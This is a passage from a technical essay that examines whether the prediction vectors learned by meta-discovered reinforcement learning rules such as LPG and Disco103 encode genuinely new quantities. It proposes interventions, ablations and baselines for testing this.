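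A spike in y before a large reward would distinguish it from the agent's own value output, but not from an ordinary value function with a shorter horizon. At a discount factor of 0.997, a reward of 1 contributes 0.94 to the value from 20 steps away and 0.997 from one step away, so the value barely changes as the reward approaches. At a discount factor of 0.9, the contribution rises more than sevenfold over the same steps, from 0.12 to 0.9.

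So the spikes could mean that y detects large rewards, or only that it contains a short-horizon value. Two situations would separate these explanations:

- The agent will receive a reward of 1 on each of the steps from one to ten steps away.
- The agent will receive a single reward of 10, five steps away.

A value function with a discount factor of 0.9 assigns nearly the same value to both, 5.86 and 5.90. A detector of large rewards should respond only to the single reward of 10.

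Future policy entropy fits the form of a general value function, with the policy's entropy as the signal to add up, but it is harder to explain as a familiar value because entropy isn't a reward. The agent's auxiliary policy output already predicts the policy at the next step, so the entropy of that predicted policy is a natural first guess at the entropy one step ahead.

That guess can be wrong when the next state is uncertain. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state where the agent always goes left and to one where it always goes right. The best forecast of the next policy is 50% left and 50% right, which has an entropy of 0.69, but the agent's actual policy will have an entropy of 0 in either state. If y predicted 0 here, it would contain information that the auxiliary output lacks. The auxiliary output also covers only one step, while the finding concerns moderate time-scales.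 A convincing test would add the auxiliary output to the baseline in the earlier entropy protocol.

The findings about large rewards and policy entropy may not be separate. In a shooting game, an agent with a target lined up will fire with near certainty, and the points arrive a few steps later. An entry of y that marked such moments would predict both low entropy and a large reward. One could separate the two signals by comparing these moments with stretches where the agent is certain what to do but earns nothing, such as walking down an empty corridor.

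The observation about images is relevant to whether y merely repeats the policy and value outputs. If y were a function of those outputs, changing a pixel could affect y only by changing at least one of them. So if y does depend on parts of the image that affect neither output, it must contain information that they don't.

However, the extra content could again be a short-horizon value. In the shooting game, a long-horizon value might depend heavily on the number of lives left, and a short-horizon value on the alien nearest to the agent's line of fire. The notes don't describe how the researchers measured which regions mattered. If they mapped only the strongest effects, the map could show different regions for two outputs that depend on the same pixels to different degrees.

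### The argument for novel semantics

Oh and colleagues say the predictions capture "novel semantics". Drawing that conclusion from the findings requires accepting four claims, which the two public accounts support to very different degrees.

| Claim | Support on the project page and in the notes |
|---|---|
| The predictions contain information about future rewards and policy entropy | Oh and colleagues report it directly |
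| The agent's other outputs contain less of this information | The notes report that the predictions depend on different image regions |
| The rule's targets put the information there | The design makes this plausible, but neither account describes a control for shared layers |
| No familiar kind of prediction explains it | Neither account mentions a comparison with short-horizon values |

The claim about what the prediction vectors contain is very likely right, since the people who made it had the agents and could measure what happened next in each game. The claim that other outputs contain less of this information is also likely, because the value output leaves out so much, but the public support for it is second-hand.

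The claim about targets is hard to establish from the predictions alone, because the agent's shared layers might carry some information about an upcoming large reward whatever targets the rule sets. But if the average target for an entry also spikes before large rewards, the rule is training the agent to predict them.

The lack of a comparison with familiar predictions matters most for the claim that DiscoRL's predictions are novel. A suitable baseline would be an agent with the same network and a few hundred hand-designed predictions, covering rewards and policy entropy at many discount factors. If those predictions reproduced the spikes, the entropy forecasts and the image regions, then the outer loop would have selected a useful set of general value functions without anyone specifying them. That would still be an interesting discovery, but it would not be the discovery of a new kind of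 prediction.

For now, the evidence best supports a modest reading of "novel semantics", in which the predictions contain forecasts that nobody assigned to them and that probably differ from the agent's value estimates. Whether these forecasts are also new to the field depends partly on whether earlier algorithms already predicted entropy. The notes are enthusiastic about the result, but they list interpretability among the open problems and say there is no clean theory yet of what each learned signal represents.

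### The analysed rule and the released rule

Luo points out that Oh and colleagues analysed what the predictions mean in Disco57. The weights they released are for Disco103, so anyone who studies the public rule is studying a different rule from the one behind the published findings.

Disco57 and Disco103 come from separate discovery runs. Oh and colleagues discovered Disco57 on 57 Atari games, and added the game collections ProcGen and DMLab-30 for Disco103. According to the notes, the Disco57 run used 128 agents and the Disco103 run used 206. A given entry of y need not mean the same thing in rules from different runs, and the overall content of y could differ too. DMLab-30 consists of first-person tasks in three-dimensional spaces, many of which involve long exploration, so predictions that help in fast arcade games may be less useful there.

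The notes report that both rules perform about equally well on Atari, but this doesn't show that their predictions are alike. In one of Luo's experiments, agents playing Catch scored 0.997 with the usual compressed scale for values and 0.999 with an uncompressed one, yet their average value prediction was spread over the equivalent of 2.2 points in one case and 1.5 in the other. The encoding of a value can therefore change with almost no effect on the score, and so can the encoding of an unlabelled vector.

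There is little direct evidence of what Disco103's predictions encode. Luo's audit examines the rule's memory, and its runs without the losses for y and z test whether agents need those predictions, not what they contain. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) gives more direct evidence. It reports that when Disco103 agents trained alongside partners that were also learning, the 600-entry prediction stayed almost uniform, with an entropy of 8.485 nats. But a distribution over 600 entries cannot have an entropy above ln 600, or about 6.40 nats, so the figure must measure something else or contain an error.

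If the predictions were almost uniform, they would be hard to reconcile with dramatic spikes, at least in those tasks. They could still contain information, because a probe can detect small but consistent differences between states. Luo and Li also describe the vector as a forecast of values and observations. Oh and colleagues don't assign it that role, and the description would need a separate test.

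The released weights make such tests possible. In the *disco-torch* version, agents go from catching 12% of pellets to catching all of them within 400 training steps, so training many agents on Catch takes little compute. But Catch is poorly suited to studying large-reward events because every reward is 1 or −1, and an agent that plays perfectly may have little policy entropy left to predict. Atari would be closer to the original analysis but is much harder to reproduce with limited compute. Luo ran 30 Disco103 agents on the full version of Pong, and none improved by even two points. Luo's agents did learn on a simplified version of Breakout, which may be a reasonable compromise.

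### GREMLIN and the role of the training games

Another discovery run could show whether forecasts of rewards and entropy are typical of the method. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) applied the DiscoRL procedure on a much smaller scale, with 32 agents at a time. The agents have the same kind of unlabelled 600-entry vector, but Gaspard measured only their returns, so the experiment doesn't yet show anything about what the vector encodes.

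Random neural networks generate the training games. One network turns the current state and action into the next state, and others determine the reward. At each step the agent loses half a point unless it picks the action that a hidden random strategy would choose. It also gains or loses up to half a point depending on the state it reaches. Every game has four actions and lasts 128 steps.

Gaspard kept only games in which a standard value-based algorithm could beat both the best single action and the best repeating sequence of actions, then selected 16 of them for discovery. After about 225 million steps, the resulting rule trained better agents than its random starting point on all 26 games tested, including six that people had designed. On those six, it did worse than DQN, which learns the value of each action with a neural network, and on five of them it also did worse than Disco103.

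These games would be a useful comparison with Atari because they contain no large rewards. The reward at any step lies between −1 and 0.5, and almost every step gives a reward or penalty. If y encodes whatever helped agents during discovery, the y learned under GREMLIN's rule is unlikely to signal rare, large rewards in advance. It might still predict policy entropy, since choosing the right action in each state accounts for half of the reward.

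To test this, researchers could run the same probes on agents trained with GREMLIN's rule and agents trained with Disco103, in the same new games. If only the Disco103 agents anticipated large rewards, y's content would appear to depend on the games used for discovery. If both did, shared layers would become a more likely explanation, and the untrained version of GREMLIN's rule would serve as a control. Comparing a single pair of rules wouldn't be enough, because two discovery runs on identical games might also differ. But Gaspard's run took about 616 GPU-hours, while Disco103's used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, so a university laboratory could repeat Gaspard's several times.

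## Whether the update rule uses what its predictions contain

A prediction vector could contain accurate forecasts of large rewards or policy entropy that have no effect on what the agent learns to do. Probes can't rule this out because they don't change the learning process. To find out whether a discovered rule uses a forecast, an experimenter has to change, remove or replace the predictions and see whether the agent learns differently.

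### Three routes from predictions to behaviour

The update rule can bootstrap, using predictions to build the targets for earlier predictions. It can also use predictions to set the policy signal, which makes an action more or less likely. If the agent is a neural network, the loss that trains the predictions can also change features that the policy uses.

Bootstrapping can't change behaviour on its own, because the information still has to reach the policy by one of the other two routes.

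The three-state chain shows how the effects differ. Suppose the rule works like an ordinary critic, the agent steps from B to C, and the predictions are 0.225 at B and 0.75 at C. The target for B is then 0.675 and the policy signal is 0.45. Replacing C's prediction with 0 only where the rule calculates the policy signal lowers that signal to −0.225. The agent immediately becomes less likely to step from B to C, although B's prediction still moves toward 0.675.

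If the replacement affects only the target, the agent becomes more likely to continue from B, as before. But B's prediction moves halfway to 0 instead of halfway to 0.675, so it ends at 0.1125 instead of 0.45. The damage appears in the next episode, when the policy signal at A is 0 instead of about 0.30, so an experiment that measured only the first update would miss it.

### Matching the intervention to the route

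The usual interventions affect different combinations of routes:

| Intervention | Later targets | Policy signal | Shared features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the later predictions that the rule receives | Yes | Yes | Only through changed targets |
| Cut the predictions from the rule's inputs for a whole lifetime | Yes | Yes | Only through changed targets |
| Give the predictions their own layers | No | No | Yes |
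| Drop the loss that trains the predictions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Substitute a known quantity and retrain the rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One can separate the first two routes by running the meta-network twice on the same experience, once with the real predictions and once with altered ones. The agent then takes its policy signal from one run and its prediction target from the other, as in the chain example.

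Small changes are best for measuring how strongly the rule responds to a prediction. To study agents' behaviour, Luo and Li copied each partly trained pair of agents 36 times, nudged one agent's action probabilities by about 0.01 in opposite directions in different copies, and let learning continue. In some copies they also undid what the partner had learned from the nudge, to check that the effect had come through the partner. The same design would work with nudges to a prediction vector, because the copies start out identical and any later difference comes from the nudge.

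Giving the predictions their own layers is the most direct test of whether their effect comes from shared features. It also makes the network bigger, so a fair comparison would give the policy in the control agents the same amount of extra capacity. In a table-based agent, any effect of the predictions must pass through the update rule.

Dropping the prediction loss is the easiest intervention to run but the hardest to interpret. The output layer for the predictions keeps its random initial weights and still passes a vector to the update rule. That vector changes as the layers beneath it learn, but it is not trained towards the rule's targets. If the agent then fails, it may have lost useful information or useful features, or the meaningless vector may have disrupted the rule's updates.

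### When the intervention itself does the damage

Removing information from a meta-network's inputs can make them unlike the inputs it was trained on. The rule may then produce bad updates even if it never used that information.

For example, the entries of LPG's prediction vector always add up to 1. Suppose a rule computed this policy signal:

π̂ = reward + 0.5 − 0.5 × (sum of the entries of y)

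The last two terms cancel for any valid vector, so π̂ equals the reward and the rule does not use anything y contains. If an experimenter replaced y with zeros, every policy signal would rise by 0.5, and the agent would start reinforcing whatever it did. Learning would collapse, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the rule depended on the forecasts in y.

A better replacement is a vector that the rule could plausibly have received, such as y from another episode of the same agent. Swapping whole sequences is best because the rule compares predictions at neighbouring states, and a random mixture would break the usual relationship between them. Retraining the rule without the predictions also avoids unfamiliar inputs, but the outer loop may then find another solution. Retraining therefore tests whether predictions are necessary for a good rule, not whether the existing rule uses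 them.

Interventions can also make a prediction seem less important than it is. If y and the conventional value output of a Disco103 agent contain the same information about distant rewards, removing that information from y alone might do little harm, even if the update rule normally uses both outputs.

Comparing tasks helps to show whether swapping predictions removes information the update rule needs or damages the rule more generally. LPG's delayed chains are suitable because a 20-step fragment can contain a whole 10-step chain but not a whole 50-step one. If the swap stopped a table-based agent from learning the long chain but not the short one, LPG probably uses y to carry information between fragments. If the agent failed at both, the swap may have broken the rule.

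### Giving LPG an ordinary value function

Oh and colleagues tested how much LPG's learned predictions matter by replacing them with an ordinary value function. In this variant, LPG-V, TD(λ) trains the value function, and the outer loop learns only how to use it to update the policy. The outer loop trains the update rule with the value function in place from the start, so the rule never receives inputs it wasn't trained on.

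On the training environments, LPG-V did much worse than LPG and was not clearly better than the hand-written algorithm A2C. Its meta-training was stable even without the regularisers that LPG needed, but it converged to a worse rule. Oh and colleagues concluded that discovering what to predict is the key to LPG's performance.

This is good evidence that letting the outer loop choose the predictions was worthwhile, at least in those environments. LPG-V's stability strengthens that evidence, since more erratic training can't explain why it did worse. But LPG-V replaces a 30-entry vector with a value at a single discount factor, so the comparison can't determine whether the better predictions are new or are ordinary values at several discount factors.

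The comparison also replaces LPG's way of learning predictions with a fixed one. LPG can change its prediction targets according to the rewards and action probabilities in a fragment, whereas TD(λ) always uses the same formula. Even if LPG's predictions ended up as ordinary values, they might become useful sooner than TD(λ)'s or keep up better with a changing policy.

Greater accuracy at the original discount factor is a less likely explanation, since TD(λ) was slightly more accurate there in the value regression. LPG could still be more accurate early in an agent's lifetime, before the predictions converge.

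Two more variants would narrow this down. The first would give the rule 30 ordinary values, each with its own discount factor, and again learn only the policy signal. If it matched LPG, ordinary values would be enough. The second would keep the prediction targets from a finished LPG rule and train a new network to produce the policy signal from the resulting vectors. If the second worked well and the first did not, LPG's predictions would contain something useful that another rule could learn to exploit. If neither matched LPG, LPG's success might depend on its prediction targets and policy signal having adapted to each other.

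### Removing parts of LPG's training

In their other ablations, Oh and colleagues retrained LPG with one component missing and tracked the average return over all 15 training environments. They removed the softmax that makes y a probability distribution, the entropy term for y, or the penalties on large policy signals and targets. A fourth version used fixed learning settings for each environment. All four changes hurt performance, and meta-training tended to become very unstable.

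The version without the softmax changes several things at once. Its 30 predictions can take any value, and the agent learns them by reducing a squared difference instead of a Kullback-Leibler divergence. Keeping the entries within a limited range may have been enough to prevent runaway targets, so the result doesn't show that LPG's predictions work because they resemble probabilities.

The entropy term is more informative, because it rewards only the spread of the predictions y, yet removing it lowered the agents' returns. This suggests that the predictions affect the policy, since otherwise the term might be expected to make no difference. The evidence is not conclusive, because the same LSTM produces the prediction targets and the policy signal, and a change in how it learns one can disturb the other.

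These tests show which ingredients helped the outer loop find a good rule, but none of them changes a finished rule's predictions while an agent learns. An entropy term, for example, could be essential for finding the rule but unnecessary afterwards.

### Disco103 without its auxiliary losses

Luo intervened on a finished rule, Disco103. One variant switches off the losses for y, for the action-specific vector z, and for the prediction of the next step's policy, but keeps the policy update and the conventional value loss. Luo compared this variant with the full rule in Catch on two grid sizes, with 18 runs per condition.

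Halfway through training, the actions were reversed for one group of agents, the reward was moved for a second, and nothing changed for a third. The table gives average scores near the end of training, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect play.

| Grid | Change at the midpoint | Full Disco103 | Without the three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | None | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| 8 × 8 | Actions reversed | 0.965 | 0.958 |
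| 8 × 8 | Reward moved | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 16 × 16 | None | 0.990 | 0.221 |
| 16 × 16 | Actions reversed | 0.905 | 0.157 |
| 16 × 16 | Reward moved | 0.947 | 0.528 |

On the small grid, removing the losses barely affected the final score, and agents without them recovered faster from both changes. Their average score over the second half of training was 0.62 after the actions were reversed, compared with 0.56 under the full rule, and 0.66 after the reward moved, compared with 0.52. On the large grid, most agents without the losses never learned to play well. With no change at the midpoint, only 4 of the 18 reached a score of 0.8 in the second half of training, compared with all 18 under the full rule.

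Disco103 can solve a simple task without trained auxiliary predictions, but something about the losses that train them becomes very important on a harder version of the same task. Testing only on the small grid would have suggested that the predictions hardly matter.

Episode lengths give little support to the explanation that larger grids need predictions that reach further ahead. The ball falls one row per step, so episodes last about 7 steps on the small grid and 15 on the large one. The agents collect experience in 29-step pieces, so even on the large grid a piece often contains a whole episode. The value output can also carry reward information across the boundaries between pieces.

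Another possible explanation is that the auxiliary losses help the shared layers learn features that distinguish positions, of which a larger grid has more. Alternatively, the rule may work with a meaningless y only when the task is easy enough for the rest of the update to compensate.

Luo's variant can't separate these explanations, and it also removes the next-policy loss, whose meaning people specified in advance. Switching off each loss separately on the large grid would show whether the unlabelled vectors are responsible. If they are, an agent with separate layers for y and z would help to show whether the effect comes from lost features or lost information.

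### The same score with different categories

In Luo's comparison of value scales, agents scored almost the same on Catch even though they spread their value predictions over different numbers of points. The audit also tested a scale that compresses the same 601 points into the range from −30 to 30, and agents using it scored 1.000.

To count the points, Luo averaged the value predictions, calculated the entropy of the average, and raised e to that power, so a distribution split equally between two points counts as 2. The count was 2.10 for the narrow scale, 2.22 for the usual compressed scale, and 1.47 for the uncompressed one.

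Much of this difference may come from the grid. An agent that predicts a return of 1 with certainty gets a different count on each scale, even though the prediction is the same. On the uncompressed scale, it can put all its probability on the point 1, which gives a count of 1. On the usual compressed scale, a return of 1 falls between two points, and splitting the probability between them gives a count of 1.97. On the narrow scale, the count is 1.53.

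The conventional value target uses the single number decoded from these probabilities, so two encodings of the same number lead to the same target. A probe can detect the extra categories, but they don't affect that calculation. They could still affect the agent indirectly, because a different target distribution changes how training adjusts the shared layers.

The rule also compresses y, so comparing its outputs for two prediction vectors is a better test of whether they work alike than comparing the vectors entry by entry.

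### A rule with a memory

Disco103's memory can change the targets for y even when the policy stays the same, so y may not have a fixed meaning.

Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, which cut the range of reward sizes on which agents could master Catch from six powers of ten to three. Luo also froze the memory partway through training and transplanted it into new agents. In each case the rule's weights stayed the same and the agent continued to learn.

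Resetting the memory narrowed the range of reward sizes over which agents scored well, but only at the small end. When rewards were a tenth of their usual size, agents scored 0.98 with the memory and 0.18 without it. Both groups scored 0.99 when rewards were their usual size and when they were 1,000 times larger.

The range of six powers of ten is approximate. Luo required a score of 0.8, and at the smallest rewards the agents averaged 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.93. In a second set of runs on different hardware, the same condition averaged 0.68, which would have shortened the range to five. The benefit of the memory is much less doubtful, because agents without it scored 0.004 at that reward size.

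The effect of the memory also depends on the task. On a version of Catch with longer episodes, agents coped with reward sizes spanning three powers of ten with the memory and two without it. In a simplified version of Breakout, agents coped with all five reward sizes tested, with or without the memory. In a simplified Freeway, agents without the memory barely learned even at the normal reward size.

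Freezing the memory did much less harm than resetting it. On a 24 × 24 version of Catch, the final score was 0.97 when the memory worked normally, 0.95 when Luo froze it after 400 of the 20,000 updates, and 0.79 when it stayed at zero. Much of the memory's benefit therefore seems to come from information that the rule stores early and doesn't need to change afterwards.

The transplants tested whether that information had to suit the new agent's environment. Luo trained donor agents for 400 updates, copied their memories into new agents, and either let the copied memory change or restored it after every update. These are the scores when the new agent's rewards were a thousandth of their usual size:

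| Source of the memory | Allowed to change | Restored after every update |
|---|---|---|
| Donor with the same reward size | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Donor with rewards a million times larger | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Random values | 0.68 | 0.44 |

An agent that built its own memory from scratch scored 0.68. The random memories test whether any unfamiliar state disrupts the update rule. When Luo held them fixed, they lowered scores somewhat, but far less than a memory from the wrong reward size did. It is therefore hard to explain the mismatched memory's failure as a general reaction to interference. With rewards 1,000 times larger than usual, however, every kind of transplant scored at least 0.99, so a mismatch is harmful only in some conditions.

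### What memory does to a fixed meaning

A toy rule shows how predictions could keep a stable meaning even though memory changes their targets. Suppose the memory m stores the typical size of a reward, and the target is:

reward/m + 0.9 × y(next state)

The prediction converges to 10 if every reward is 1 and m is 1, and also if every reward is 0.001 and m is 0.001. It always represents value in units of the typical reward, so a probe for ordinary value trained in the first environment would be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in the second. If m were stuck at 1,000 in the second environment, the prediction would converge to 0.00001, which is probably too small to be useful.

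Disco103 may do something like this, but Luo measured agents' scores in these experiments, not how y changed. The memory also helps set the policy targets, so it could make agents robust to small rewards without changing what the predictions mean.

For a rule with memory, a fixed point is naturally defined as a combination of predictions and memory that updates leave unchanged on average. If every starting memory leads to the same combination under a given policy, the meaning of the final predictions depends only on the policy and the environment. If different memories persist and lead to different predictions, interpreting y also requires knowing the agent's history.

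An experimenter could easily adapt LPG's convergence test to this question by freezing a policy, starting two copies of the agent with different memories, and checking whether their predictions converge. A second test would be to train a probe on agents with one frozen memory and apply it to agents with another. If the probe still worked, the contents of y would be stable enough to interpret without reference to the memory.

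Probing the memory could also mislead. At the end of training on Catch, about 99% of the variation in the memory's contents was between agents with different reward sizes, so a probe could presumably identify the reward size very easily. But when Luo intervened on particular directions within the memory, none of the eight comparisons showed a clear effect. Changing the whole memory does have an effect, but nobody has yet identified which part of the memory is responsible.

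### A nearly uniform prediction vector

Luo and Li propose a different role for Disco103's predictions. In agents whose partners were also learning, the 600-entry prediction vectors were almost uniform. Luo and Li conclude that these predictions had lost much of their predictive detail but still acted as a regulariser, keeping the policy from settling on a few actions too early.

The reported entropy of 8.484 to 8.485 nats is above the maximum possible for 600 entries, which is about 6.40 nats. Luo and Li give this maximum as 8.4850, but an entropy that high would require at least about 4,840 outcomes, even if all were equally likely.

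Some simple explanations don't fit. Converting the correct limit to bits gives 9.23, and adding the entropies of two uniform 600-entry distributions gives 12.79. Eight 600-entry distributions treated as one would have 4,800 outcomes and a limit of 8.476, which is close but still too low. The smaller reported value is at least 0.0005 below the stated limit, while Luo and Li report a divergence from uniform within 0.0001. For a distribution over a fixed set of outcomes, the shortfall from the limit should equal the divergence from uniform.

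The vector may still have been nearly uniform if the error affected the entropy and its limit in the same way. A divergence of 0.0001 would mean the entries typically differed from 1/600 by about 1.4%. The perturbation experiment described earlier could show whether the rule responds to such small differences.

Even if the vector was nearly uniform, the changing partners may not have been the cause. Luo and Li argue that the partners drove the predictions towards uniformity, but they report nearly the same entropy throughout training. An output layer with small random weights also starts out close to uniform, so the predictions may never have moved far from their starting point. Comparing the entropy at the first update with that of an agent training alone would help to distinguish the two explanations.

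The measured entropy also depends on whether the predictions are averaged first. In the single-agent audit, Luo averaged the value predictions before calculating their entropy. If Luo and Li did the same here, the average could be nearly uniform even though each prediction was sharp, provided different states favoured different entries.

Their description of the vector as 600 bins trained to forecast future values and observations for each action is also doubtful, because nothing in the vector's design makes it a forecast of either. Value has its own output, Luo's list of the agent's outputs includes no forecast of observations, and the 600 entries don't correspond to points on any scale.

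### Does the vector work as a regulariser?

The evidence for regularisation comes from an ablation. When Luo and Li turned off the auxiliary loss, policy entropy was 0.228 lower and the policy's gradients were larger. Both effects have a reported p-value of 0.00049, the smallest possible in a two-sided sign-flip test with 12 paired groups of runs, so each effect went in the same direction in all 12.

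This makes it very likely that the auxiliary loss helped keep the policies varied. The reason is less certain. The loss might regularise the shared layers, or the rule might set better policy targets when its predictions are properly trained, and dropping the loss interferes with both.

A nearly uniform vector also makes the regulariser explanation somewhat puzzling. For a softmax output trained by cross-entropy, the gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target probability. If the predictions and targets were both nearly uniform, these gradients would be tiny and the loss would have little influence on the shared layers. The explanation is more plausible if the targets were sharp but inconsistent, because the predictions would then average out to nearly uniform while individual updates still pushed the shared layers in different directions. Measuring the entropy of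 the targets would distinguish these cases.

The failure on the 16 × 16 version of Catch allows a direct test of the proposal. A random agent catches the ball about once in 16 attempts on this grid and once in 8 on the small one, so settling on a few actions too early could be especially damaging. One could turn off the auxiliary losses and add an ordinary entropy bonus to keep the policy exploring. If the agents then learned as well as they do under the full rule, the losses would probably matter mainly as regularisers. If they kept exploring but still failed, they would be missing something else, such as the features that the losses help to build or the information in the predictions.

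## When a discovered prediction counts as new

Whether a discovered prediction is new depends on what it is compared with. It can differ from an agent's value estimates and still be familiar to researchers. It could be a rediscovery of a known prediction, a variant of one, or a new kind.

A rediscovery is a quantity that already has a complete definition, such as ordinary value at a discount factor of 0.995. One can test for this by computing that quantity directly and checking, in new environments and under new policies, that it predicts the discovered vector as well as the vector predicts it. The test needs both directions because a vector that contains value may also contain other things. Differences that can't affect learning shouldn't count. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models rewrite reinforcement learning algorithms as code, and one winning algorithm multiplied the usual squared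 error by 0.5. *RLDISCOVER* scores that loss as unchanged because a different learning rate would have the same effect.

A variant is a prediction that belongs to a known family but has unfamiliar settings, such as the signal it sums or its discount factor. Researchers can test whether a discovered prediction is a variant by fitting those settings in some environments, freezing them, and checking whether the result still matches it in other environments and under other policies.

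A discovered prediction counts as a new kind only if it fails that test for every family on a stated list and the failure is repeatable. If separately trained agents disagree about the part of the prediction that no family explains, that part could be noise or unfinished learning.

The list must restrict which signals each family can add up, because an unrestricted general value function can reproduce any numbers. For any function f of the state, the discounted sum of the signal f(s) − γf(s′) is f(s), because successive terms cancel. Suppose f is 5 at A, 2 at B and 7 at C in the three-state chain, and γ is 0.9. The signals are 3.2, −4.3 and 7, and their discounted sum from A is 3.2 − 3.87 + 5.67 = 5. This match doesn't explain where the 5 came from. Changing the policy reveals such a match, because these signals give the same total under every policy, while most real forecasts depend on what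 the agent will do.

Whether a prediction counts as new also depends on when it is judged. The quarter-turn prediction would have looked like a new kind to anyone who knew only ordinary discount factors, but since the 2018 work on complex discount factors it has counted as a variant of a known kind.

### Large rewards and several horizons

By these tests, the values decoded from LPG's predictions are not new, because values at several horizons belong to a known family. But Oh and colleagues say only that the predictions can "almost recover" the value functions, and the rest of the prediction vector could still hold something unfamiliar.

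DiscoRL's forecasts of large rewards are probably variants of known predictions. Even a prediction that responded to a single reward of 10 but not to ten rewards of 1 could be a general value function whose signal is 1 when a reward exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value would be 0.59 for a reward of 10 five steps away and 0 for the ten small rewards.

### Future entropy is already part of a known value function

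Future policy entropy looks like a better candidate for novelty, but maximum-entropy reinforcement learning already adds entropy to value. It gives the agent a bonus for keeping its policy varied, so the value of a state becomes:

V(s) = the expected sum of γᵏ[r(k) + αH(k)] over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here r(k) is the reward k steps from now, H(k) is the policy's entropy at that step, and α sets the size of the bonus. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for the value of an action. As with ordinary value, the target has a unique fixed point when rewards are bounded, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

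Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 per step forever with a fully predictable policy, or 0.95 per step by choosing at random between two equally good actions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ordinary values are 10 and 9.5. The random policy has an entropy of 0.69 at every step, so adding an entropy bonus with α = 0.1 raises its value to 10.19, above the predictable policy's 10.

This formula combines reward and entropy in one number. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) separates them. It introduces SAC-D, a version of the maximum-entropy method soft actor-critic (SAC) that learns a separate value for each component of the reward and treats the entropy bonus as one more component. That bonus starts at the next step, so the value learned for it is a discounted forecast of future policy entropy, multiplied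 by α. A published agent therefore had a separate output for future entropy three years before DiscoRL.

Oh and colleagues found entropy forecasts in DiscoRL's predictions that nobody had specified. That doesn't make them new to the field, because SAC-D also forecasts entropy. If DiscoRL's forecasts have a shorter horizon, they would be a variant of SAC-D's.

### New combinations and new uses

Even if each of its predictions is familiar, DiscoRL could still be new in how it combines them or in what its rule does with them. The tests above apply only to the individual predictions.

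The claim about use is easier to test. In a maximum-entropy critic, raising the forecast entropy bonus after an action by 0.1 raises that action's score by 0.1, whatever the state. An experimenter could make the equivalent change to a DiscoRL agent's predictions and measure how the policy targets change. If the rule made smaller policy updates where the agent predicted that entropy would soon fall, it would be using a familiar forecast in a different way. The public evidence on DiscoRL doesn't include this measurement.

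Several winning algorithms in *RLDISCOVER* differ from a standard method only early in training. On a walking task for a simulated four-legged robot, the winner adds a term whose weight falls from 0.1 to 0, after which the algorithm is exactly the standard one. Anyone who tested it only late in training would call it a rediscovery and miss the term that changed how the agent learned. LPG's published tests would miss similar early differences because they examine converged predictions.

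### Discovered algorithms that people could read

Other projects have discovered algorithms or predictions that were easier to identify, mostly because people had fixed more of the structure beforehand.

Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, searched over loss functions made of at most 20 operations, such as adding, multiplying by a constant or taking a maximum. Each search evaluated about 20,000 programs, keeping and mutating the ones that trained the best agents. Starting from random programs, a search on two simple control tasks arrived at the standard temporal-difference loss:

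[Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))]²

Q(s, a) is the agent's score for an action, and the maximum is over its scores for the possible next actions. When the search used only the pole-balancing task, it found the same loss without γ. Both losses are readable formulas. But people had already decided that the agent would usually take the action with the highest Q, and had supplied γ as an input, so the search had much less left to discover than LPG's outer loop did.

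When the researchers started the search from the standard loss, it found a loss they call DQNReg, which is δ² + 0.1Q, where δ is the difference inside the brackets above. DQNReg matched or beat the baselines on almost all of the training and test tasks, and its Q-values stayed well below the true ones. The loss is short enough that we can work out what it predicts. Its slope with respect to Q is 2δ + 0.1, which is zero when δ is −0.05, so each prediction settles 0.05 below its usual target. This is the same as subtracting 0.05 from every reward, so the unfamiliar loss still produces a familiar prediction, the value function of a task with those lower rewards. In the three-state chain with γ = 0.9, the predictions become about 0.67, 0.81 and 0.95 instead of 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

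Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022), in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, learned a different part of the algorithm. They kept a conventional critic and trained a small network to set how strongly to discourage large policy changes, which PPO discourages by clipping. The network's inputs all came from two numbers, an action's advantage A and the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one. They limited the inputs partly so that they could plot the whole function and look for patterns.

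They then wrote down a formula with the same main features. The update maximises ρA minus a penalty, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

- if A ≥ 0, the penalty is ReLU[(ρ − 1)A − 2 tanh((ρ − 1)A/2)]
- if A < 0, the penalty is ReLU[A log ρ − 0.6 tanh(A log ρ/0.6)]

Under the new formula, the incentive to raise the probability of an action with an advantage of 1 shrinks gradually, and is still 79% of its original strength when the probability has doubled. PPO with a clipping width of 0.2 removes the incentive once the probability has risen by 20%. When the advantage is −1, the new formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and raises it again if it falls further. This keeps the agent from abandoning an action that only looks bad at the moment.

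Agents trained with the formula performed as well as those trained with the network. The network had also learned sharp spikes near ρ = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so Lu and colleagues suspect they were mostly artefacts. A complete description of a learned function can therefore include useless details, and training new agents with a simplified version is a good way to find out which details matter.

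*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) used an outer loop to determine what to predict, as LPG does, but required every prediction to be a general value function. One network took observations from the next few steps as input and output the signals to be summed, along with the discount factors on Atari. A second network learned to predict the discounted sums. The outer loop adjusted the first network according to how well the agent then learned its main task.

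In the strictest experiments, these forecasts alone trained the features that the policy used. The agents reached optimal policies in two small navigation tasks, where predicting the next reward or using randomly chosen signals gave notably worse policies. The forecasts were evidently useful, but each is at most a variant within a known family, because the design allows nothing else. A neural network produces the signals, and the researchers judged them by how much they helped, without trying to name them. A reader who knows the family knows how the prediction bootstraps, but not what it predicts in a particular game. *Discovering Object-Centric Generalized Value Functions From Pixels* (2023) narrows this down by producing each signal from a separate slot meant to represent an object.

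The targets that Xu and colleagues learned online in 2020 are harder to interpret. In Catch, the agents played perfectly, which showed only that the targets involved some form of bootstrapping. On eight Atari games, the researchers measured the squared difference between the learned target and V-trace, a standard target that corrects for outdated experience, and found that the two stayed close only in Pong.

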